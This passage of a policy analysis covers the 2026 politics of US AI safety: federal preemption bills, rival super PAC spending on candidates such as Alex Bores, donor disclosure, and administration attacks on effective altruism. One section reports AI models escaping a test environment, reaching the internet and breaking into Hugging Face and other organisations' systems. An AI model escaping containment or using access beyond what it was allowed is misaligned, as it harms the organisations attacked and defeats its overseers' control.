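The campaign against preemption brought safety groups many allies, but Leicht thinks it also left them unable to accept a good offer. His example is again the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in draft on 4 June 2026. The 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

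On audits, the draft went further than any state had. Illinois's bill, which Pritzker had not yet signed, would require one audit a year starting in 2028. Someone concerned only with catastrophic risk might have accepted the draft as a starting point and negotiated the details.

Leicht argues that the safety groups could not make this trade because of the alliance they had joined to defeat the moratorium. He describes its members as including both Democratic convention delegates and people from the right-wing website Breitbart. They agreed that Congress should not stop states from regulating AI, but on little else. A child safety group or a trade union would gain almost nothing from audits of frontier models and would lose state laws that it values, so the safety groups would have been giving up something that belonged partly to their allies.

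According to Leicht, the advertisements that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran against Trahan left out the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht fears that the next member of Congress who is willing to trade something for AI safety will remember what happened to Trahan and keep quiet. He concedes that the draft was unlikely to pass anyway.

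The safety groups were not alone in rejecting the draft. House Democrats did so within hours, and Levy reports scathing criticism from leading members of both parties. Not everyone approved of the draft even on safety, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) mentions a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Leicht wanted a well-funded group to argue for the draft, but even that group probably could not have saved it.

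The argument for waiting was that time favoured the states. Each new law raised the minimum that a federal bill would have to offer, and voters were becoming more worried about AI. A group that abandoned its allies in June would also have faced the next moratorium without them. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia also objected to the length of the freeze, saying at an event: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A state that discovered a new danger in the first month of the freeze might have to wait for Congress to deal with it.

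Later events mostly support the groups' decision to wait. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties for AI developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting. It left alone laws that protect minors, cover businesses that use AI, or apply to everyone. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stronger state laws would survive. That would be much better for safety groups than the June draft.

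The July bill also weakens Leicht's claim about the alliance, because it divides the allies' interests. The state laws at risk are the ones that AI safety groups won, while child safety groups and unions would keep most of what they have. At the event Keith covered, Fiefia himself said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the states should keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The National Governors Association took a similar position in November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Allies who think this way might accept a narrow safety deal that left their own laws alone.

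Even with better terms, a federal law may not pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte, Trahan's Republican co-author, had not agreed to her changes by 1 December, and she may have to go on without him. Trump, whose administration had spent a year trying to weaken state laws, could veto any bill that passed. Keith reports that Fiefia, Schruers and Butler disagreed about most things, but that none of them was confident a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year.

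Delay hurts safety groups more than it hurts their allies. A union can wait for a better bill under the next president, but a law passed then may come too late for people who expect AI to become dangerous within a few years. Until a federal law passes, they depend on existing state laws. California has required developers to publish safety plans since January 2026, but audits will not be compulsory anywhere until 2028.

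## Adding campaign money to charitable grants

In August 2025, part of the AI industry set out to make it harder for the legislators who wrote these laws to win elections. It launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with $100 million to support politicians friendly to the industry and oppose those it thought were holding AI back. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates they help. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) lists the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the backers. The network's leaders were Josh Vlasto, who had worked for the Democrat Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt, who had worked for the Republican Mitt Romney.

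They wanted to repeat the success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost her Senate primary in California. If such a group defeats a few prominent opponents and rewards allies in both parties, other politicians may decide that regulating the industry isn't worth the trouble.

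A charity that had lobbied for an AI bill still could not ask anyone to vote for the bill's author, so donors who wanted to defend a legislator in an election had to give to a different kind of organisation.

### Public First

The main one was Public First, which Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded a few months after Leading the Future appeared. It has four parts:

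- Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards and need not name its donors.
- Public First PAC, a super PAC that works with both parties.
- Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC that backs Democrats.
- Defending Our Values PAC, a super PAC that backs Republicans.

Leading the Future also has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. Separate names are useful in primaries, where a Republican voter may distrust an advertisement from a group that also helps Democrats.

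Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February, explaining that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts". It gave another $20 million in July. Both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and Anthropic said that Public First Action could not use them to influence any candidate's election. But if other donors would otherwise have paid for the education work, Anthropic's gifts freed their money for elections.

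Public filings covered only a small part of Public First's money. At the end of March 2026, Public First's three super PACs together held less than $3 million, while Carson said the nonprofit had more than $50 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Leading the Future had about $51 million. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, a quarter of it in the previous ten days (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Anthropic had made only its first gift by then, so about $60 million must have come from other donors.

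After the November election, Public First said it had spent more than $63 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives that figure and at least $54 million for its opponent, Leading the Future. Public First, which set out to counter the industry's spending, may therefore have outspent Leading the Future, even though the latter had talked of having $140 million. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political money, counted $79 million from all AI super PACs in House and Senate races. Her total is lower than the two networks' combined spending, probably because their figures include state races, issue advertising or running costs.

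### Giving directly to candidates

Employees of AI companies also gave hard money, meaning donations made directly to a candidate's campaign. In 2026 a person could give a candidate $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, and the campaign had to disclose donors who gave more than $200. Despite these restrictions, hard money is the most useful kind for a candidate, because the campaign can use it to hire staff, hold events or change its message overnight. A super PAC has to guess what the campaign needs, and a clumsy advertisement may hurt the candidate it is meant to help.

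Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* analysed federal filings up to the end of March 2026. It found 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, worth more than $300,000. The Anthropic donors gave over $12,500 each on average, which implies that there were about 70 of them. The average is high because the three largest donors gave more than $285,000 between them. The median donor gave campaigns $6,500.

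Transformer searched Federal Election Commission (FEC) records for donors who listed one of the two companies as their employer. The method misses small donations and depends on accurate forms. One person who had left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 was still listed as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of donations.

Employer records also don't explain why people gave. Anthropic's staff gave the most to Bores ($186,000) and Scott Wiener (more than $110,000). Wiener was running for Congress in San Francisco, where many of them live, and they may have liked his policies unrelated to AI. Bores was running on the other side of the country, so his work on AI is a much more likely reason for their donations. Transformer suggests that effective altruism influenced the donors, because the movement encourages people to give where they expect money to do the most good. That is plausible, but the filings cannot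 confirm it.

Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main donor, as the article disclosed. Some of Coefficient Giving's employees had given to Bores and Wiener, so Transformer was praising a strategy that its funder's staff had adopted. Readers can check the totals against public records, but the phrase "secret weapon" warrants more caution. By the end of June, 45 Anthropic employees had given Bores $254,000, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Public First spent about $15 million on him, so each dollar from the employees would have needed nearly 60 times the effect of a super PAC dollar for their gifts to have mattered as much.

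Campaign donations also show disagreement within OpenAI. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposed Bores. Sixteen OpenAI employees gave Bores $86,000, and one gave $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his politically active staff were on the same side. He gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC, and five employees gave it another $2.2 million.

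Anthropic also has a conventional corporate PAC. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that employees fund AnthroPAC voluntarily, with each giving up to $5,000 a year, and that it will donate to candidates from both parties. By the time of Transformer's article, it had raised $119,019 and had not chosen any candidates.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

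Bores, a state assembly member and co-author of New York's AI safety law, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for Jerry Nadler's Manhattan congressional seat. Leading the Future made him its first major target. By 19 February it had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages against him, and Public First's Democratic arm was entering the race with $450,000 (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026)). By June, these sums had grown many times larger.

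| Source of money | Side | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | For Bores | $15 million |
| Other super PACs favouring AI safety | For Bores | $4 million |
| Anthropic and OpenAI employees, to his campaign | For Bores | $340,000 |
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Micah Lasher | $10 million |

The total for the super PACs supporting Bores comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Other counts differ by a few million dollars. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal records for The Intercept, found that the two main networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, out of $50.7 million in all the year's primaries.

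Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, ahead of Bores with 35% and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, with 11% (City & State, 2026). In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". He had co-sponsored Bores's bill in the Assembly and also favoured a moratorium on building data centres, so his win was not a defeat for AI regulation.

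After Bores lost, Leading the Future could claim to have beaten its most prominent target, and Public First had failed to elect its most prominent ally. But the money may not have decided the race. Lasher was the favourite and had other advantages, including the support of Governor Kathy Hochul and of Nadler, his former employer, who wanted Lasher to succeed him (West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”*). Counting Bloomberg's money, outside groups and donors spent about $19 million for Bores and about $18 million against him or for Lasher, so the two sides' spending may largely have cancelled out.

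The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. Calvin had supported Bores's cause for years, and Bores might have risen anyway, since candidates in a crowded primary often start in single digits and gain support as voters learn their names. But a state assembly member probably would not have attracted $19 million in outside support if nobody had attacked him first.

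To separate these effects, a researcher would need to know how Bores would have done without the $8 million against him, the $19 million for him, or both. No other race in the district offers a fair comparison. Comparing results across many districts would be better, but this is also difficult because super PACs avoid hopeless candidates and spend heavily when a race looks close. A candidate's chances therefore often affect how much they spend, as well as being affected by it.

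Leading the Future may have cared more about influencing politicians elsewhere than about the Manhattan race. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future warned them that it would oppose anyone who pushed AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First promised to support those who did. A state legislator deciding whether to write an AI bill now knows that it might bring $8 million in attacks, but also that somebody might spend twice as much defending her.

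Leading the Future lost some of its own support by making that threat. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Brockman's role that he dropped plans to give another $25 million. In October, Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among its funders, publicly distanced himself from the group, and his spokesperson said he would not give again.

### The November results

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won (59%), as did at least 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future (at least 85%), with two of its races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. These rates are a poor guide to influence. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, describes how such groups give small sums to near-certain winners to gain their loyalty and improve the groups' record,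 and those candidates would almost certainly have won without the money.

The better-documented cases give a more mixed picture:

| Candidate | AI network's involvement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener, Democrat, California | Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him | Won |
| Manny Rutinel, Democrat, Colorado | Public First spent $600,000 against his Republican opponent | Won |
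| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | Public First spent over $1.6 million on her primary | Won |
| Pete Ricketts, Republican, Nebraska | Public First spent $263,000 on his primary | Won |
| Rhett Marques, Republican, Alabama | Public First spent $960,000 on his primary | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida | Leading the Future spent over $300,000 in the primaries | Won |
| Laurie Buckhout, Republican, North Carolina | Leading the Future spent $509,000 on her primary | Lost |
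| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana | Leading the Future spent about $590,000 | Lost |
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina | Leading the Future and a linked group spent $4.8 million | Lost |

Wiener and Rutinel had led efforts to regulate AI in their states, so their election to Congress matters to safety groups however they won. Public First may have helped Rutinel, who unseated a Republican incumbent. But Democrats had a very good year, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler describe wins in places the party had thought out of reach in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. The same national swing could explain why several of the Republicans Public First backed lost.

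Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The strongest evidence for this is Graham's defeat in South Carolina, because the state had voted for Trump by 18 points in 2024 and she was the industry's biggest bet in a competitive general election. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The crypto industry also failed in Ohio, where it spent more than $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

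But voters were angrier about data centres than about catastrophic risk. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with helping Democrats win, and on the same day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. People who voted against Graham because of their electricity bills did not necessarily want audits of frontier models. Public First benefited from the anger about data centres but cannot claim to have caused it.

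By then, both networks had largely withdrawn from competitive races. Just before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election campaigns. One explanation is that association with AI money had become a liability. Leading the Future gave TechCrunch a different explanation, though both could be true. It said it had concentrated on primaries because spending there did more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

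Winning candidates did not always adopt their backers' views. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. The group may still have bought enough access for its purposes, since blocking a bill takes fewer allies than passing one. Its spokesman said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

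### Disclosure for AI companies, privacy for donors

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, but it does not say who funds it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* explains why this matters more for a group that spends on elections than for one that only holds events or commissions polls:

1. A super PAC must publish its donors' names.
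2. If a donor gives to Public First Action instead, and Public First Action passes the money to a super PAC, the public record names only Public First Action.
3. The filings then available showed that at least $5.5 million had reached Public First's super PACs this way.
4. None of it could have come from Anthropic, whose gift was not for elections.
5. Other people had therefore put at least $5.5 million into elections without voters being able to learn who they were.

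The hidden sum was probably much larger by the end of the Bores race, when Public First had spent about $15 million on him. The gifts from Amodei and the five Anthropic employees total only $3.2 million. Two other named donors, an AI researcher at Berkeley and an engineer at Google DeepMind, gave $500,000 and $250,000. There may be more named donors, but at the end of March the super PACs had almost no money and the nonprofit had plenty, so the rest probably came from the nonprofit.

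Leading the Future disclosed its donors more fully than Public First did. Transformer found that the super PAC named all its donors, and federal records list the Brockmans' gift and a combined $50 million from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm (Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026)). The network also has a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which almost certainly has donors of its own that it does not name. But the super PAC had given money to that nonprofit, whereas at Public First the money went from nonprofit to super PAC.

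The industry's openness has limits too. OpenAI says that its president, Brockman, gave in a personal capacity, which lets the company stay officially out of the midterms while he is among their largest donors. Perplexity, an AI company barred from spending on federal elections as a government contractor, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a technically separate entity. These arrangements are awkward for the donors, but reporters could find and criticise them because the names were in the filings.

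Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, as a general policy. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, told Transformer that the group wanted to amplify public demand for safeguards, and accused "anti-regulatory voices" of trying to buy the election. That explains why the group is spending money, but not why it keeps its donors' names private. Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000 under his own name, offered more of a defence, saying that the use of a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard", which is true in Washington.

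A better defence is that the two kinds of disclosure have different purposes. An AI company's safety plan, unlike a donor list, can reveal a danger that people have no other way to learn about. Donors may also fear retaliation. OpenAI had already subpoenaed several of its critics while looking for links to Elon Musk, and an employee of an AI company might reasonably worry about her job if she publicly funded her employer's opponents.

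Neither point removes voters' interest in knowing who paid for an advertisement. That interest is unusually strong here because many disclosed donors own shares in companies that the winning candidates will regulate, and the hidden donors may too. Fear of retaliation might justify protecting a junior engineer who gives $5,000, but it is a weaker reason for hiding a multimillionaire who gives $2 million. Public First could have asked its larger donors to give directly to its super PACs, as Amodei and Cohen did. By not doing so, it revived the complaint from Politico's sources in 2023 that safety money was influencing politics through intermediaries.

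Some critics see little difference between the two sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) combines more than $180 million from donors including Anthropic, OpenAI figures and Andreessen Horowitz's founders, and describes a small group of AI donors copying the crypto industry. It treats safety money as part of the industry's effort to choose its own regulators. Public First and Leading the Future disagree sharply about what the rules should be, but a voter who thinks AI companies should not choose members of Congress can object to both.

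### A response to the industry more than to the backlash

Public First was mainly a response to the industry's entry into elections. Its founders said they wanted to counter anti-regulatory voices, Anthropic complained about the other side's resources, and Cohen said that Leading the Future in particular had motivated him. Once their opponents had a super PAC, safety advocates had reason to want one too, even without attacks on effective altruism or its donors. By the test used for other changes, Public First does not count as an adaptation to the backlash against funders.

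When Leading the Future launched, its leaders said it would oppose "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment". Critics of the safety funders had been saying much the same since 2023. Kovacevich thinks Anthropic's support for state AI laws provoked the industry into forming the group. If he is right, success in the states led to Leading the Future, which led to Public First. Hostility to the people behind the laws may have made the industry's donors more willing to give, but those donors would have disliked the laws anyway.

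The spending makes it harder for safety groups to call themselves nonpartisan. Public First can fairly call itself bipartisan, because it backs candidates from both parties. It has a Republican co-founder and a Republican super PAC, and it helped Ricketts and Marques. One reader of Transformer's article complained that Public First had funded Trump-aligned conservatives with no real commitment to AI safety against moderate Republicans. But backing candidates means taking sides, and by far the largest sum went to a Democrat in Manhattan. In Colorado, Public First's money helped turn a Republican seat Democratic.

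Anthropic made the problem worse days before the election. It gave $900,000 to California Democratic Party committees and voter-turnout groups, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026), which relies on a New York Post report of a state disclosure. A party spokeswoman said the contributions would "help us elect Democrats up and down the ballot". Anthropic had written in February that its policies "aren't partisan". That may still be true, but the donation gives Republicans who read about it less reason to believe that the company is nonpartisan.

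Campaign spending also hurts charities that took no part in it. A think tank that has never endorsed a candidate may receive grants from people who also gave to Public First, and its staff may have donated to Bores as individuals. The law treats the grants and the political donations as separate, and the think tank is not responsible for how its donors vote or spend. But a Republican senator who meets its researchers may still remember that its donors paid for a campaign against his colleague.

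Public First plans to do more campaigning. Its post-election memo, described by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026), sets out a campaign to make AI a leading issue in 2028, from the presidential race to the state legislatures. Leading the Future, which has $30 million left according to the memo and just over $20 million according to Stan, also intends to spend in 2028. Safety groups that want to stay out of elections will then have to explain to both parties how they differ from groups that spend tens of millions of dollars on candidates and share their aims and often their donors.

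## Whether the changes protected funders and grantees in autumn 2026

In September 2026, seven weeks before the midterm elections, the Trump administration campaigned openly against effective altruism. Funders and grantees could now find out how much their new names, donors and allies were worth against a hostile government. A change might have protected them in any of these ways:

- Escaping attack. Critics leave the organisation alone, or do not connect it with effective altruism.
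- Keeping money and legal standing. Critics attack, but donors keep giving, and no agency revokes the group's tax status or demands its files.
- Keeping influence. Lawmakers still meet the group's staff and consider its proposals.

An organisation can have money, influence or safety from political attacks without having the other two. For example, a foundation may keep giving away a billion dollars a year after the Pentagon insults it. An obscure think tank is safe from such insults but has no influence.

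### From the July incidents to the September memo

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that develops open-source AI tools. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three other organisations during security tests. In a letter of 10 August, a group of 19 members of Congress asked the Speaker of the House to arrange hearings with both companies' chief executives (MeriTalk, *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*).

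Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both companies, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". DataRepublican, a right-wing online investigator, said the post had 170 million views. Four days later Dario Amodei published an essay asking the government and the AI companies to slow development together. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI endorsed it within hours, according to The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper.

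Trump rejected the idea on 14 September, telling Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "The whole thing is a hoax." By the next day the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports both, and also that Trump's adviser David Sacks claimed groups linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold,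 2026) describes the posts as a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

Some of this anger was older. Forlini reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military. He was probably referring to a quarrel over Anthropic's refusal in February to lift its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that work without human intervention. Peter Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, suggests that this refusal may explain why the administration targeted Anthropic.

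The following week Curi and Caputo obtained a memo that was circulating in the White House. It was not an official document, because its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there, but AFP called it "a White House memo" in Khaleej Times. Singer describes it as an opposition research file. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser also named Dario and Daniela Amodei as builders of the movement's network, and called their family and professional ties "The Anthropic knot". The adviser brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds as well, but did not connect any of them to Dario Amodei.

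Officials mostly attacked the movement and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Coefficient Giving appears only indirectly in the extracts that Curi and Caputo published, through its former leader's marriage to Daniela Amodei. This is weak evidence that its changes had protected it, because Dario Amodei had just asked the whole industry to slow down and was a better target than a grantmaker under any name. Sources told the two reporters that Trump's surrogates saw him as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on AI safety.

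Amodei's denials that he belonged to the movement did not help him either. Reporters printed them and then listed his ties to it. The Standard's explainer opens with "Dario Amodei says he is not part of it", then says his personal and professional circle is "entwined" with the movement. His case was a hard test of distancing, because he had given the administration other reasons to dislike him. A little-known think tank might benefit more from dropping the label.

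### Old names and old grants

Critics and reporters easily recognised Open Philanthropy under its new name, Coefficient Giving. Scribner calls it "an EA-linked organization now known as Coefficient Giving", and Yáñez-Richards also gives both names. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles nonprofits for conservative readers, still describes "Open Philanthropy" as part of the EA movement in its profile of Coefficient Giving. The Stanford Review uses only the new name, but identifies it as the organisation of "effective altruist Dustin Moskovitz". Coefficient Giving had never said that it wanted to escape its past, so being recognised was not a failure by its own standards.

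The funder also still faced criticism for old grants. In February 2026, Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* attacked it for supporting criminal justice and immigration groups. A spokesperson replied that the grants had been meant to improve public safety, cut government spending and keep families together, and had ended in 2021. Open Philanthropy had moved its criminal justice work to a separate organisation, Just Impact. A critic still added up the grants despite that move, the funder's new name and the five years since the grants ended.

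The same thing happened with animal welfare. Good Ventures stopped funding work on invertebrate welfare in 2024, but shrimp still appeared in the memo two years later. DataRepublican emphasized research by Rethink Priorities, a think tank aligned with effective altruism, which she summarized as giving 32 shrimp or three chickens the same "moral weight" as one human. She conceded that the researchers did not claim to set absolute ratios of worth. Critics of this kind object to the beliefs of the movement's members, and those beliefs remain public after a foundation stops funding work on them.

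Funders also could do little about who belonged to the effective altruism movement. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of members leaned left. They were mostly white and male, with an average age of 32, which made the movement easy for Republicans to caricature.

### How critics trace the links

The Stanford Review set out to show that effective altruists had planned the public alarm over AI. Its investigation covers Coxon's resignation, an open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development, and an independent report on the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous AI behaviour. It connects the people involved in several ways:

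- Grants. Redwood Research had received money from Coefficient Giving, the FTX Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute.
- Former jobs. Page Hedley, whose group Guidelight supported the open letter, had been a director at Longview Philanthropy.
- Political donations. Hedley's colleague Steven Adler had given to Public First's super PAC for Democrats.
- Forum accounts. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had had an account on the EA Forum since 2014.
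- Private lives. The article mentions a marriage, a shared flat and several former relationships.

Donor diversification only affects the grants, and here it gave the Review more to write about. Someone worried about depending on Moskovitz would see Redwood's four donors as a strength. The Review treated them as four more links, since "EA megadonors" funded them all. Glasspool Malone and Malone, in *The Machine That Decides What You Know*, likewise describe funders, nonprofits and Anthropic as one "surprisingly small and interconnected world". They have a point about overlapping staff and ideas, but the donors disagreed about important grants, which a map of connections alone doesn't show. Tallinn, for example, supported the Foundation for American Innovation after Good Ventures had stopped funding it.

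Keeping donors' names private does not prevent reporters from linking a group to effective altruism. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* covers Irreplaceable, a new group recruiting paid organisers for student walkouts at more than 100 colleges. Protos could not say who funded the group, but called it "effective altruism-linked" because one of its strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety. It also cited the founder of an AI safety fellowship, who had described Irreplaceable as originating from the center. A published list of donors would have let readers check how fair the label was.

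Some of The Stanford Review's claims are wrong or unsupported:

- It states that Tallinn founded and currently leads the Future of Life Institute. He was one of several founders, and the article offers no evidence that he runs it.
- It describes Public First as "primarily funded by Anthropic". By the end of July Anthropic had given $40 million to a group that had raised at least $100 million. It was a very large donor, but other people had supplied most of the money.
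- It reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte took donations "from Anthropic". American companies may not give directly to candidates for Congress, so the money must have come from employees or from the company's PAC.

The evidence of planning is stronger in Coxon's case. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his post, which came from an account that was less than a week old and had no followers. Nathan Calvin of Encode and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo were among the first to share it. Coxon had clearly arranged publicity in advance, and people in safety groups may well have known he was about to resign. But people who resign in protest often do this, and the Review documents no payment to Coxon or instruction from a donor. No funder arranged for OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, and the Review itself calls the break-in "a standalone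 cybersecurity incident".

DataRepublican describes a looser method. After Coxon's post, right-wing users of X suspected a campaign and began looking up who funded the groups involved, starting with METR. She writes that the label "effective altruism" kept coming up as they compared results. She then announced a map of the whole network. People who search this way find existing connections, but they are unlikely to notice anyone who agrees with Coxon and has no connection.

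### Conservative grantees

A right-of-center grantee could have helped its donors by telling Republicans that AI safety was a conservative cause and the attacks were a distraction, but none of the main accounts of September quotes one doing so. The Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Family Studies, which had both taken money from safety-aligned donors, do not appear in those accounts as defenders or targets. The two groups had little to gain from defending a movement that the president's advisers were calling a cult, and they could argue for AI safeguards without mentioning it. They may also have made the case in private, where it would be more effective.

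Humans First, which Joe Allen of Steve Bannon's War Room had joined, became a target well before September. In May the Washington Examiner ran a story on its "odd origins" among effective altruists. Having a MAGA spokesman made the group more interesting to investigate. But no published grant links it to a safety-aligned funder, so it is better evidence of the risk of recruiting conservative allies than of what happens to conservative grantees.

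The Republicans who did most for AI safety that month seem to have acted for their own reasons. On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and other cases of "AI models going rogue", according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. OpenAI had disclosed the attack itself, so Hawley did not need a grant-funded think tank to learn of it. For Obernolte, who had co-written a federal AI bill, support from Anthropic's side could be a liability. The Stanford Review cited the company's rank as his top campaign contributor as a reason to distrust him.

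### Singer's reply, and a funder's silence

Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the movement's founders, at first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. He asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. He cited GiveWell's estimate that donors had sent its recommended charities $2.6 billion, enough to save more than 340,000 lives. He also cited a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists. In that survey, 61% said they would put the movement's resources into reducing the present suffering of people and animals, while 35% favoured longer-term causes, which then included AI safety.

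These figures show that effective altruism is not only about AI. They are a weaker reply to the memo, whose author complained that the movement preferred foreigners to citizens and shrimp to families. Most of the lives on GiveWell's list are abroad, and many of the 61% want to help animals. Someone who thinks Americans should help people at home first could accept all of Singer's numbers and like the movement less as a result. The survey is also out of date on AI, as Singer admits, since concern about it has grown inside and outside the movement.

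Singer's argument about AI itself is stronger. He has often complained that effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction, so he has no record of "doomerism" to defend. He now thinks controlling AI is no longer a long-term question. He fears that Trump, as he did with climate change, is turning it into a partisan weapon, which would make international cooperation impossible. He thought the memo's use of his most controversial views on other subjects was irrelevant, because its author had not shown that those views influenced the movement.

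Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had chosen to explain itself more, told AFP that AI safety now got the most emphasis, but that it "would be false to say EA is AI safety". Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can saw the attacks as a sign of success, saying that the movement was now large enough to influence the world and "that's getting noticed".

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have answered the September attacks in public. Its February reply to Fox News concerned other grants. Its silence fits Moskovitz's "less is less" approach to publicity, and may have been sensible while officials were focused on Amodei. But it also left Singer and Robinson to answer for grants they do not control.

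### Money and legal standing

No safety-aligned funder or grantee is known to have lost its tax status, or received a federal demand for documents, because of the attacks. Nor is any congressional committee or federal agency known to have opened an inquiry into safety-aligned nonprofits as a group by the start of December 2026. The nearest inquiries concerned other people:

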